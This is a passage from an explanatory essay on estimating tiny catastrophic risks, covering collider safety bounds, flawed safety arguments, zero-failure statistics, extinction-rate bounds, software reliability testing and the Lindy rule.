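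| Strangelets | Moon: gold on iron, RHIC's energy | no limit |
| Strangelets | Rate of supernovae | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The more closely natural collisions have to resemble RHIC's, the fewer qualify and the weaker the bound becomes. Jaffe and colleagues preferred 2 × 10⁻¹¹ because they thought strangelets would form more easily at lower energies and that iron was heavy enough to stand in for gold.

Even these bounds fail under special assumptions. If strangelets appear only at rest midway between the two colliding nuclei, those from RHIC would be slow and could survive, while those on the Moon would be moving fast and would break up in the lunar soil, so the Moon's survival would be no evidence that RHIC is safe. The star argument avoids this problem, but it fails if strangelets decay after, say, a thousandth of a second, which is long enough for them to start consuming the Earth but much too short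 for them to end up in a star. Jaffe and colleagues considered these assumptions contrived and relied on theory instead. They also pointed out that defeating a bound doesn't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

### What the early bounds were worth

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent listed ways the strangelet bounds could fail. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he asked whether the bounds would be low enough even if they held, and multiplied them by a world population of six billion. A probability of 10⁻⁵ then amounts to 60,000 expected deaths. A probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ amounts to 120, and nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

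In the first version of their report, Jaffe and his co-authors wrote that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it, and in the revised version they don't say what risk is acceptable. Dar and his colleagues wrote that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and at a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per run, the Earth would have about a 63 percent chance of being destroyed in that time.

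In a 2015 note, Kent guessed how such able physicists had gone wrong. They had shown that if RHIC were likely to destroy the Earth, the Moon would almost certainly be gone. But showing that RHIC is safe also requires ruling out a *small* chance of disaster, and the Moon's survival is much weaker evidence against that. Suppose the true risk equals one of the lunar bounds. The expected number of dangerous strangelets in the Moon's history is then one, and the Moon had a 37 percent chance of escaping. Its survival favors no risk over a risk of that size by a Bayes factor of only about 2.7. For a factor of 99, the risk would have to be 4.6 times the stated bound.

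Kent objects to the bounds, not to the theory. A bound is the highest risk that the evidence allows, and he stresses that the true risk may be zero, as it is if current theory is right. But Brookhaven's public reassurances had relied heavily on the bounds, and he seems to me clearly right that the bounds for strangelets were not enough by themselves to justify those reassurances.

Kent's own standard is more debatable. British policy on nuclear waste did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Five people are roughly a billionth of humanity, so Kent infers that a yearly risk of killing everyone should be well below 10⁻¹⁵, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. This is a threshold for action, and he concedes that it leaves out the benefits of the research. Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a much looser "asteroid test", on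 which a collider is acceptable if it is less likely to cause extinction than an asteroid is, at around 10⁻⁹ a year. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton reportedly would have accepted a risk of three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, thought that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high. The strictest and loosest of these thresholds differ by a factor of more than a billion, so people who agreed about the physics could still disagree about whether to switch on a collider.

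### Only survivors can look

The bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for vacuum decay has a different flaw. If the vacuum had decayed in our part of the universe, nobody would be here to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that all observers find that their planet has survived, however common such catastrophes are. Regions like ours might typically last only 10,000 years, and we might be an exception. On this view, our survival has a Bayes factor of about 1, so it provides almost no evidence about the rate.

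Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation as evidence instead of its survival. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, but that date could have been different. If decays were frequent, few regions would last that long, and most observers would find themselves on planets that had formed much earlier. Using a model of when habitable planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once in 1.1 billion years on average. They combined this limit with Jaffe and colleagues' claim that natural collisions would cause at least a thousand times as many disasters as accelerators would. The resulting yearly risk from accelerators is at most 10⁻¹².

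Kent also rejected this correction, objecting in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that a strangelet or an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet. A planet's chance of surviving from its formation until observers appear is then the same whether it formed early or late, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence about the risk. Kent is right about strangelets and asteroids, but vacuum decay would stop later planets from forming. In the longer version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use the formation date mainly for vacuum decay, and rely on the survival of other planets and old stars for the other risks. So I think their correction holds up better than Kent allows.

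He has a stronger objection to the factor of a thousand. He says the work of Jaffe and colleagues supports only a factor of ten on cautious assumptions. Those assumptions are probably false, but nobody has shown that their chance of being true is small compared with 10⁻¹², so the figure of 10⁻¹² does not follow.

### Black holes at the LHC

The reassuring calculation about black holes assumed that gravity has its ordinary strength, but by the time CERN was preparing the LHC, that assumption was in doubt. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might then produce microscopic black holes. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory undermined the reasons that Frank Wilczek, who co-wrote the RHIC report, had given for thinking that accelerators could not make them.

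In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano assumed that the Large Hadron Collider could make black holes and asked what would happen next. Such a black hole should evaporate in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds, by a process that Stephen Hawking predicted. Nobody has observed this process in a black hole, but physicists have derived it in several ways.

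If black holes did not evaporate, many would start out with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have been making these charged black holes for billions of years. Friction with ordinary matter would have stopped them inside the Earth or, for the heavier ones, inside the Sun, yet neither has been destroyed.

That leaves black holes that neither evaporate nor keep their charge. Neutral ones made by cosmic rays would fly through the Earth and the Sun, but a few from the LHC might be slow enough to stay in the Earth. How fast these would grow depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If it is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole would need longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have got stuck in white dwarfs, which are small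 and extremely dense stars, and destroyed them, yet astronomers see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old. These two ranges overlap and together cover every possible distance, so the Earth would not be in danger at any of them.

Giddings and Mangano conclude that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but they give no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) also found no basis for concern, and added that data from RHIC had strengthened the case against strangelets. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, did the same kind of analysis for a proposed collider with several times the LHC's energy.

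### The chance that the argument is wrong

Could anyone really have a credence of 10⁻⁴⁰ in a disaster? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a figure like this is only the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. Write X for the disaster, A for "the argument is sound", and P(X|A) for the probability of X given A. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

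A safety report supplies P(X|A). Anyone who wants P(X) also needs the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is. In the example that Ord and colleagues use, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and even if it is flawed the chance of disaster is only 1 in 1,000. The two parts are

- argument sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion
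- argument flawed: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and 99.9 percent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Replacing the report's one in a billion with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would barely change the total. Once an argument gives a very small probability, the only way to become surer is to make the argument more reliable or find another one.

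Doubt about the argument could in principle lower the probability as well as raise it, but when P(X|A) is almost zero, nearly any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues note that near 100 percent, such doubt lowers the credence instead. It hardly matters for moderate probabilities. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw cannot move a 10 percent risk by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

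Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the same point for a wider audience in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). He distinguishes the confidence a model gives from the confidence a person should have after allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. His opening example is an election model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Suppose that one such model in a hundred is badly broken, and that when it is broken the race is even. The incumbent then has a 0.5 percent chance of losing, so someone who knows nothing else about the race should be 99.5 percent sure of the result. This brings the odds from a billion to one down to about 200 to one.

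### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract scientific papers. In a large database of biomedical research, about 1 in 16,000 papers had been retracted. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted, but they allow that physics may do better than medicine.

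An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations. Ord and colleagues give examples of each:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth.
- **Model.** In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
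- **Calculation.** NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In hospitals, where a slip can kill, 1 to 2 percent of drug doses are wrong.

Small error rates add up in a long argument. The star-based bound for RHIC takes about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument has a 0.3 percent chance of containing one, which is more than a hundred thousand times the bound. The safety case for RHIC also contained an actual flaw, the problem with survivors, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out when the collider had been running for five years.

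These rates depend on what counts as a flaw. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, but most came from rounding or copying. If any error counts as a flaw, P(not A) is high, but P(X|not A) is tiny because most errors don't affect the conclusion. If only a fatal error counts, P(not A) is much lower. It would be a mistake to combine the rate of minor errors with the danger from fatal ones. The survivor problem in the RHIC safety argument was a serious flaw, but correcting it still left a very low bound on the risk.

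For the LHC, Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety case is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if they grant that the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They think it would be overly bold to assume that without a further argument, and they conclude that the LHC's safety report should not be treated as settling the question.

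### A second argument

A second safety argument helps because it may still hold if the first one fails. If two arguments like the one in the example each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, both fail once in a million cases. The total risk then falls from about 1,000 in a billion to 2 in a billion. But the two arguments may share an assumption, and if it is false, both fail. The table shows how quickly the chance of a shared flaw reduces the benefit.

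| Share of each argument's flaw risk that comes from a common assumption | Chance that both fail | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 percent | 11 in a million | 12 in a billion |
| 10 percent | 101 in a million | 102 in a billion |
| 50 percent | 500 in a million | 501 in a billion |
| All | 1,000 in a million | 1,001 in a billion |

Even a 10 percent overlap makes the risk about 50 times what it would be with full independence. Such overlap is a real worry for RHIC because, as Kent notes, the cosmic-ray bounds also rest on theoretical assumptions about strangelets, so they are not independent of the theoretical case.

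Ord and colleagues think the black hole analysis is better in this respect, since each part matters only if the one before it fails. A shared assumption even strengthens this analysis. Giddings and Mangano explain that black holes would lose their charge through a quantum process similar to evaporation. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too, and charged black holes would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago. The Earth would therefore be in danger only if black holes lost their charge but did not evaporate.

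### Whether the reasoning proves too much

No argument is perfectly reliable, so the formula seems to forbid every activity. For example, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil has less than a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of ending the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a similar objection called "Pascal's mugging", which is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block almost any activity by claiming it risks a big enough disaster.

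Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world. *Not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. Schwitzgebel made a similar distinction when he took dreams seriously and dismissed brain-stealing aliens. The reply works for pencils, but a collider is a harder case because people can describe a mechanism for the disaster and most physicists think the mechanism does not exist.

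The deeper form of the objection is that P(X|not A) may itself be tiny. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one in a million chance of winning if the draw is fair, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has rigged the draw. Unless there is some reason to think they rigged it for this ticket, its chance of winning is still about one in a million, so doubt about the draw's fairness doesn't change the estimate. The example with the billion depends entirely on its second "1 in 1,000", for which Ord and colleagues offer no evidence. They acknowledge that we have very little idea what P(X|not A) should be for the LHC.

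When a safety argument fails, we are left with the credence we would have had without it. The remark by Jaffe and colleagues therefore matters, because a hole in the Moon argument is no evidence that dangerous strangelets exist. A disaster would still require all four of their conditions to hold. Giving each condition an independent 20 percent chance would put the probability of disaster at 0.16 percent, almost exactly the limit that Ord and colleagues set for the LHC. At 10 percent each, it would be 0.01 percent. Some of the conditions also make each other less likely, since the forces that would make strange matter negative would also tend to make it fall apart. But the low estimates for all four come from the same theory of quarks, which physicists cannot yet apply reliably to strange matter, so one misunderstanding could make several of the estimates too low.

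So I think the objection succeeds against any fixed rule that a flawed argument leaves a 1 in 1,000 risk, but not against the formula. Someone who sets P(X|not A) at 10⁻²⁰ needs a reason for that number, as does someone who sets it at 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that reports should be taken at face value, the risk in their example is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

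With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if there is one, the risk from a collider would also be 10⁻⁷. Both inputs are guesses, and the second is probably too high. Even so, they would justify being 99.99999 percent sure that the machine is safe. The expected death toll would be about 650, which is within the limit of 1,000 that Ord and colleagues use as an illustration. By Kent's standard, the risk would be about a hundred million times too high.

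## What a long record without failure can show

Part of the safety case for the colliders was that the Moon has survived billions of years of natural collisions. People make the same argument about many other things that have never gone wrong. A long record without failure rules out high failure rates, but how low a rate it can rule out depends on the length of the record.

### The zero-failure bound

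Suppose that a machine fails in each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For small *p* this is close to e^(−*np*). A clean record is unlikely if *p* is high, so the bound on *p* depends on how small a probability we allow for the record. The expression equals 5 percent when *np* is about 3 and 1 percent when *np* is about 4.6. So *n* trials without failure put the failure rate below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence and below 4.6/*n* with 99 percent confidence. After 300 clean trials, those limits are 1 percent and about 1.5 percent.

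"Confidence" in this sense means that if the failure rate were 3/*n* or more, a record without failure would occur at most 5 percent of the time. A credence also requires a prior. Someone who initially gives equal weight to every failure rate between 0 and 1 will end up about 95 percent sure that the rate is below 3/*n*, but someone with good reason to expect frequent failures will be less sure.

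Showing a lower failure rate takes more trials than becoming more confident about the same rate. Going from 95 to 99 percent confidence takes about half as many trials again, and even 99.9999 percent takes less than five times as many as 95 percent. But showing that the rate is ten times lower, with the same confidence, always takes ten times as many.

### Natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied this reasoning to humanity. Our record of survival covers every natural hazard our ancestors faced, including any undiscovered ones that a list of hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes would miss. Based on fossils from Ethiopia, that record is about 200,000 years long. The study assumes a constant hazard rate *μ*, the probability of extinction in a given year for a species that has survived until then,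 so the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*μt*). If the rate varied, the bound applies to its average.

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors compared each extinction rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, at which humanity's survival so far would have been almost certain. That survival is a tenth as likely at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and a millionth as likely at 1 in 14,000. Starting the record at an earlier date gives tighter bounds on the rate.

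| Start of the record | Years | Yearly risk that makes survival a tenth as likely | Yearly risk that makes survival a millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

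The paper claims only "modest confidence" for the weaker standard, which is right because a Bayes factor of 10 raises a 50 percent prior to just 91 percent. It claims near certainty for the stricter standard. A Bayes factor of a million does raise the probability of the lower rate above 99 percent, provided its prior was at least about 1 in 10,000.

The bottom row needs more caution than the others. Several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, so only the genus as a whole survived throughout. A genus with several species may also be harder to wipe out than the single species that remains.

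Even the weakest bound in the table, 1 in 14,000 a year, limits natural extinction risk to about 0.7 percent per century. So it seems reasonable to be more than 99 percent sure that natural causes will not end humanity in the next hundred years. The same evidence does not justify that confidence about the next million years. The 200,000-year record does not firmly rule out a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, and at that rate humanity would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting a million years.

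### Survivorship bias

The cosmic-ray bound on vacuum decay failed because nobody could have survived to observe a decay. A similar doubt applies to a species' long record of survival. If a species needs a long time to develop science, any species that can date its own fossils will find that it has survived for a long time, even if most species die out before they get that far.

To measure the effect, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a waiting time before a species can study its own past. In their simplest model, this step has the same chance *θ* of happening each year. Only species that reach it can do the calculation, and allowing for that changes the likelihood of an extinction rate *μ* to

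e^(−*μt*) × [1 + (*μ*/*θ*)(1 − e^(−*θt*))]

If the step usually comes quickly, the bracket is close to 1 and the original bounds hold. The bias is worst when the step is so slow that *θ* is almost 0, but the bracket then rises only to 1 + *μt*. That loosens the bound of 1 in 87,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

Survivorship bias has only a small effect because species that survived by luck would also have developed science quickly. Suppose that science takes a million years to develop on average, but that species typically die out after 1,000 years. The few species that develop science will do so after about 1,000 years on average, and will look back on a record of that length, not one of 200,000 years.

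The bounds become much weaker, however, if science takes a fixed time to develop. If every species needed exactly 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of the human record would count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors find this implausible. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, a species has about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years (they write 1 in 200 million). Anyone who attributes our survival to such luck has to explain why science could not have come early through similar luck. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors think it would be extremely overconfident to call early science even less likely than our survival.

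This is much like Christiano's principle, and AGB's reply applies to it too. If science requires a long series of slow steps, the chance of finishing them all within 10,000 years could really be that small. In one of the study's own models, which has 16 steps, it is less than one in a trillion. The study cites art and advanced tools that appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the timing varied, but it falls far short of showing that science could have arrived in 10,000 years.

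Other species provide better evidence, because human observers could exist no matter how quickly other mammals died out. The study's highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. The median species on the human branch of the family tree lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions occur about once every 30 million years, even counting the smaller ones. So if natural causes gave humanity a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the danger would have to be specific to our species.

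Large supervolcanic eruptions are the one hazard that may be frequent enough to cast doubt on the bounds, since one estimate puts them 17,000 years apart. But the most severe eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, did not wipe out humanity, and most of the great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time.

### Risks that humans create

None of this covers nuclear weapons or other dangers of our own making, because the calculation assumes that the risk is no higher now than it was over the period of the record. For nuclear weapons, that period is only about 80 years. Eighty years without extinction rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a yearly risk above about 3.7 percent, and a risk that high would leave humanity about a 2 percent chance of surviving a century. One can reasonably believe that the risk is far lower, but the argument for that has to rest on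 evidence other than the record.

The study suggests that human-made risks are probably larger, though it describes this claim as far more speculative. It cites John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If we assume, without estimating it from evidence, that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, then the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the study's loosest bound.

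The bound is still useful for natural dangers that modern life makes worse. Someone who thinks that a natural disease, spread by air travel, has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of ending humanity must also think that modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous as they used to be, and can fairly be asked why.

### Software that must almost never fail

Software engineers face the same arithmetic with much stricter targets. A standard requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive. A system that just met the requirement would still have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

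By the zero-failure bound, showing with 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. For 99 percent confidence, it takes about 525,000 years. Both periods are longer than *Homo sapiens* is known to have existed. A thousand copies running continuously would still need 340 years to reach 95 percent confidence.

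Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, came to the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers with one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten.

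Running the tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. If a program receives one input a month in normal use and testers can feed it ten a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second and usually keeps its computer busy, so testers can't run it much faster.

Testers can also repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini show that this has diminishing returns, using data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once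 in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only more testing can show that it has not. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs and found that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last fault that kept a program from meeting the target.

Combining several versions of a program does not solve the problem either. It helps only to the extent that the versions fail independently, and testers would have to establish that independence to the same standard.

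### What the prior has to supply

If testing cannot show that a program is reliable enough, most of the confidence has to come from what engineers knew beforehand. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a program runs for 1,000 hours of testing without failure, and an engineer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. Under one prior that would allow this conclusion, she already gave the program a 46 percent chance of lasting that long before the test, so the test raises her estimate by only 4 percentage points.

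That result depends on the shape of the prior. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard family of smooth curves, but a prior that concentrates probability on a few failure rates can give a very different result. Suppose the engineer gives a program a 10 percent chance of being perfect and a 90 percent chance of having a fault that causes a failure once every 100 hours on average. If the program then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, she should be more than 99.9 percent sure that it is perfect.

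Now suppose she moves one percentage point from the bad case to a fault that shows up once in 100,000 hours. After the same test, she is only 91 percent sure that the program is perfect. A program with the rare fault passes the test almost as easily as a perfect one, much as Herreshoff's perfect forgery passes for a real driver's licence. She therefore needs the prior argument to show that a rare fault is much less likely than no fault, because the test provides almost no evidence of that.

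A good record with earlier products might supply such an argument. If a method of writing software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the engineer started with no idea of its success rate, her credence that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92 percent, and it takes 98 to reach 99 percent. A success here is a product that met the extreme target, and for most products nobody knows whether it did. A mathematical proof that the program is correct could justify a higher credence, but the proof may contain a mistake, and it covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini add that if a proof turned out to be wrong, we would learn nothing from this about the true failure rate. Ord and colleagues had the same difficulty with flawed safety reports.

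Engineers rarely have beliefs detailed enough to specify a complete prior, so later researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, then uses the result least favourable to the system among all the priors that fit those beliefs.

Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure that a reactor's shutdown software fails at most once in 10,000 demands, but can't be more specific. In the worst case, the failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if she is right and just above that if she is wrong. A run of tests without failure is then practically equally likely either way, so she stays at 90 percent however long she tests. If she can instead defend being 90 percent sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, then even in the worst case, about 27,000 demands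 without failure would make her 99 percent sure of the original claim. To be sure that testing will raise her confidence, she therefore needs a prior argument for a stronger claim than the one she wants to establish.

The tests must also be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive conservative bounds that allow for doubt about independence, and apply them to a nuclear plant's protection system. They find that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long series of tests that resemble each other. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extends the worst-case method to the probability that software will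 run without failure. Both methods derive their results from assumptions that the assessor must supply.

Regulators have mostly accepted this problem. The airliner requirement excludes software faults, and the certification guidelines of the time set no numerical target for software because no method could verify one. British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Extremely reliable software may still be possible. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers may well succeed, but Littlewood and Strigini think they would not know it until the product had been used a great deal.

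### The Lindy rule

After a clean record of some length, how much longer will it last? One simple answer is that something of age *s* has an even chance of lasting another *s*. More generally,

P(survive to *t* | survived to *s*) = *s*/*t*

so the chance of reaching three times the present age is one in three. This is the Lindy rule, which Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, traces to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who took the name from an anecdote about comedians' careers.

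The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived the rule by assuming that the present is not a special moment. Suppose that something has existed for *s* years and will last *T* years in all. If the present is a random moment in its life, the fraction *s*/*T* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It will last more than *t* years in all if *s*/*T* is smaller than *s*/*t*, and the probability of that is *s*/*t*. The same reasoning gives a 95 percent chance that the time remaining is between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times it. Gott (1993) applied this reasoning to *Homo sapiens* in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* and obtained a total lifespan of 0.2 to 8 million years.

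When the derivation treats *s* as known, it tacitly assumes that the fraction *s*/*T* is evenly spread for things of that particular age. This may not hold even if the fraction is evenly spread over all the moments at which someone could ask. Ord explains that if everyone estimated in each year of their life that they had as long left as they had already lived, half of all those estimates would be too low and half too high. But nearly all the estimates at age 5 would be too low, and nearly all those at 80 too high.

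Gott later supplied a prior that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of *T*, which means a density proportional to 1/*T*. The longer something lasts, the less likely we are to observe it at exactly age *s*, and this contributes another factor of 1/*T*. Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to 1/*T*² for lifespans longer than *s*, so the chance that *T* exceeds *t* is again *s*/*t*.

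Gott also tested his 95 percent ranges. Of the Broadway plays running when his paper appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within their ranges. The same held for about 94 percent of 313 world leaders. These results are good, but they test the ranges across things of many different ages, where the random-moment assumption is enough. They don't show that the rule is right for something whose age is known. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, concluded that Gott's proposal contains "a grain of truth" but lacks the universal predictive power Gott claimed for it.

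The rule also follows from a prior on the hazard rate, with no assumption about random moments. Suppose that the rate *λ* is constant but unknown, and that all values are equally likely beforehand. The chance of surviving to *t* at a given rate is e^(−*λt*), so

P(survive to *t* | survived to *s*) = ∫ e^(−*λt*) d*λ* / ∫ e^(−*λs*) d*λ* = (1/*t*) / (1/*s*) = *s*/*t*

where both integrals run from 0 to infinity. Littlewood and Strigini derive the same formula for software. The object need not be getting any sturdier. Its survival is evidence against high hazard rates, so the observer's estimate of the rate falls while the rate itself stays the same.

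Ignorance about the hazard rate does not determine a single prior. The seemingly neutral flat prior is very pessimistic about long lifespans. If every rate from 0 to one failure an hour is equally likely, the prior credence in a rate below one per billion hours is one in a billion. That nearly rules out extremely reliable software before anyone has tested it, and Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the prior "rather unrealistic". The obvious alternative is to give equal weight to every order of magnitude of the rate, but when there have been no failures, the resulting probabilities cannot add up to 1.

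The rule also holds only if the hazard rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. Ord shows that if the rate cannot fall below some fixed level, the chance of survival eventually drops exponentially, much faster than *s*/*t*. If the hazard grows as a power of time, long survival is less likely than the rule implies, though the expected remaining life can still increase with age. If it grows exponentially, as it does in human old age, the effect disappears. Anyone who knows more about a thing than its age should use that knowledge too.

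When all the assumptions hold, the rule gives a probability of survival of 99 percent or more only for a further 1/99 of the present age. That is about 2,000 years for a species 200,000 years old and ten hours for a program that has run for 1,000 hours. Anyone who accepts the rule must also be 99 percent sure that a thing will not reach 100 times its present age, and 99.9 percent sure that it will not reach 1,000 times. That confidence comes from the prior, since nobody has yet observed the thing at those ages. People who apply the rule to the future of civilization therefore have to defend the prior first.

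## Whether humanity could survive a billion years

In December 2020, AGB applied the Lindy rule to civilization in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Civilization is about 10,000 years old, so the rule gives it an even chance of lasting another 10,000 years. If it does, it will be 20,000 years old and have an even chance of lasting another 20,000, and so on. Reaching a billion years takes between 16 and 17 doublings, and the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 100,000. Anyone who accepts this estimate is about 99.999 percent sure that civilization will not last that long.

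AGB was responding to people who say the future is too uncertain for anyone to be more than 99 percent sure that humanity will be gone within a billion years. The dispute matters to longtermism because much longtermist reasoning assumes at least a small chance of an enormously long future. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a major consideration, or the most important one, in choosing what to do now. Humanity can expect to last another billion years only if the yearly risk of extinction falls to about one in a billion. AGB wanted to know why anyone thinks it will, and had mostly heard vague answers about superhuman AI or space settlement.

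Under the doubling rule, the risk of extinction already falls as civilization ages. The hazard rate at age *t* is 1/*t* a year, which is 1 in 10,000 now and will be one in a million once civilization is a million years old. If civilization instead faced an even chance of extinction in every period of 10,000 years, its chance of lasting a billion years would be 1 in 2^100,000, a denominator with about 30,000 digits. AGB thought that even odds for the next 10,000 years were very generous, because estimates of particular dangers suggested that the risk was rising. Before encountering the effective altruism movement, AGB would probably have given humanity less than a 10 percent chance of reaching the year 3000, compared with 91 percent under the doubling rule.

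### The habit of counting in percent

AGB suspected that people stop at 99 percent only because they count in percent. Someone used to basis points, which are hundredths of a percent and common in finance, might say "one basis point" for a very unlikely event where other people would say "1 percent", a number 100 times as large. The choice of unit should not affect anyone's beliefs about humanity. AGB had also seen people give oddly similar chances of survival for a million years and for a billion, as if they had not taken in how much longer a billion years is.

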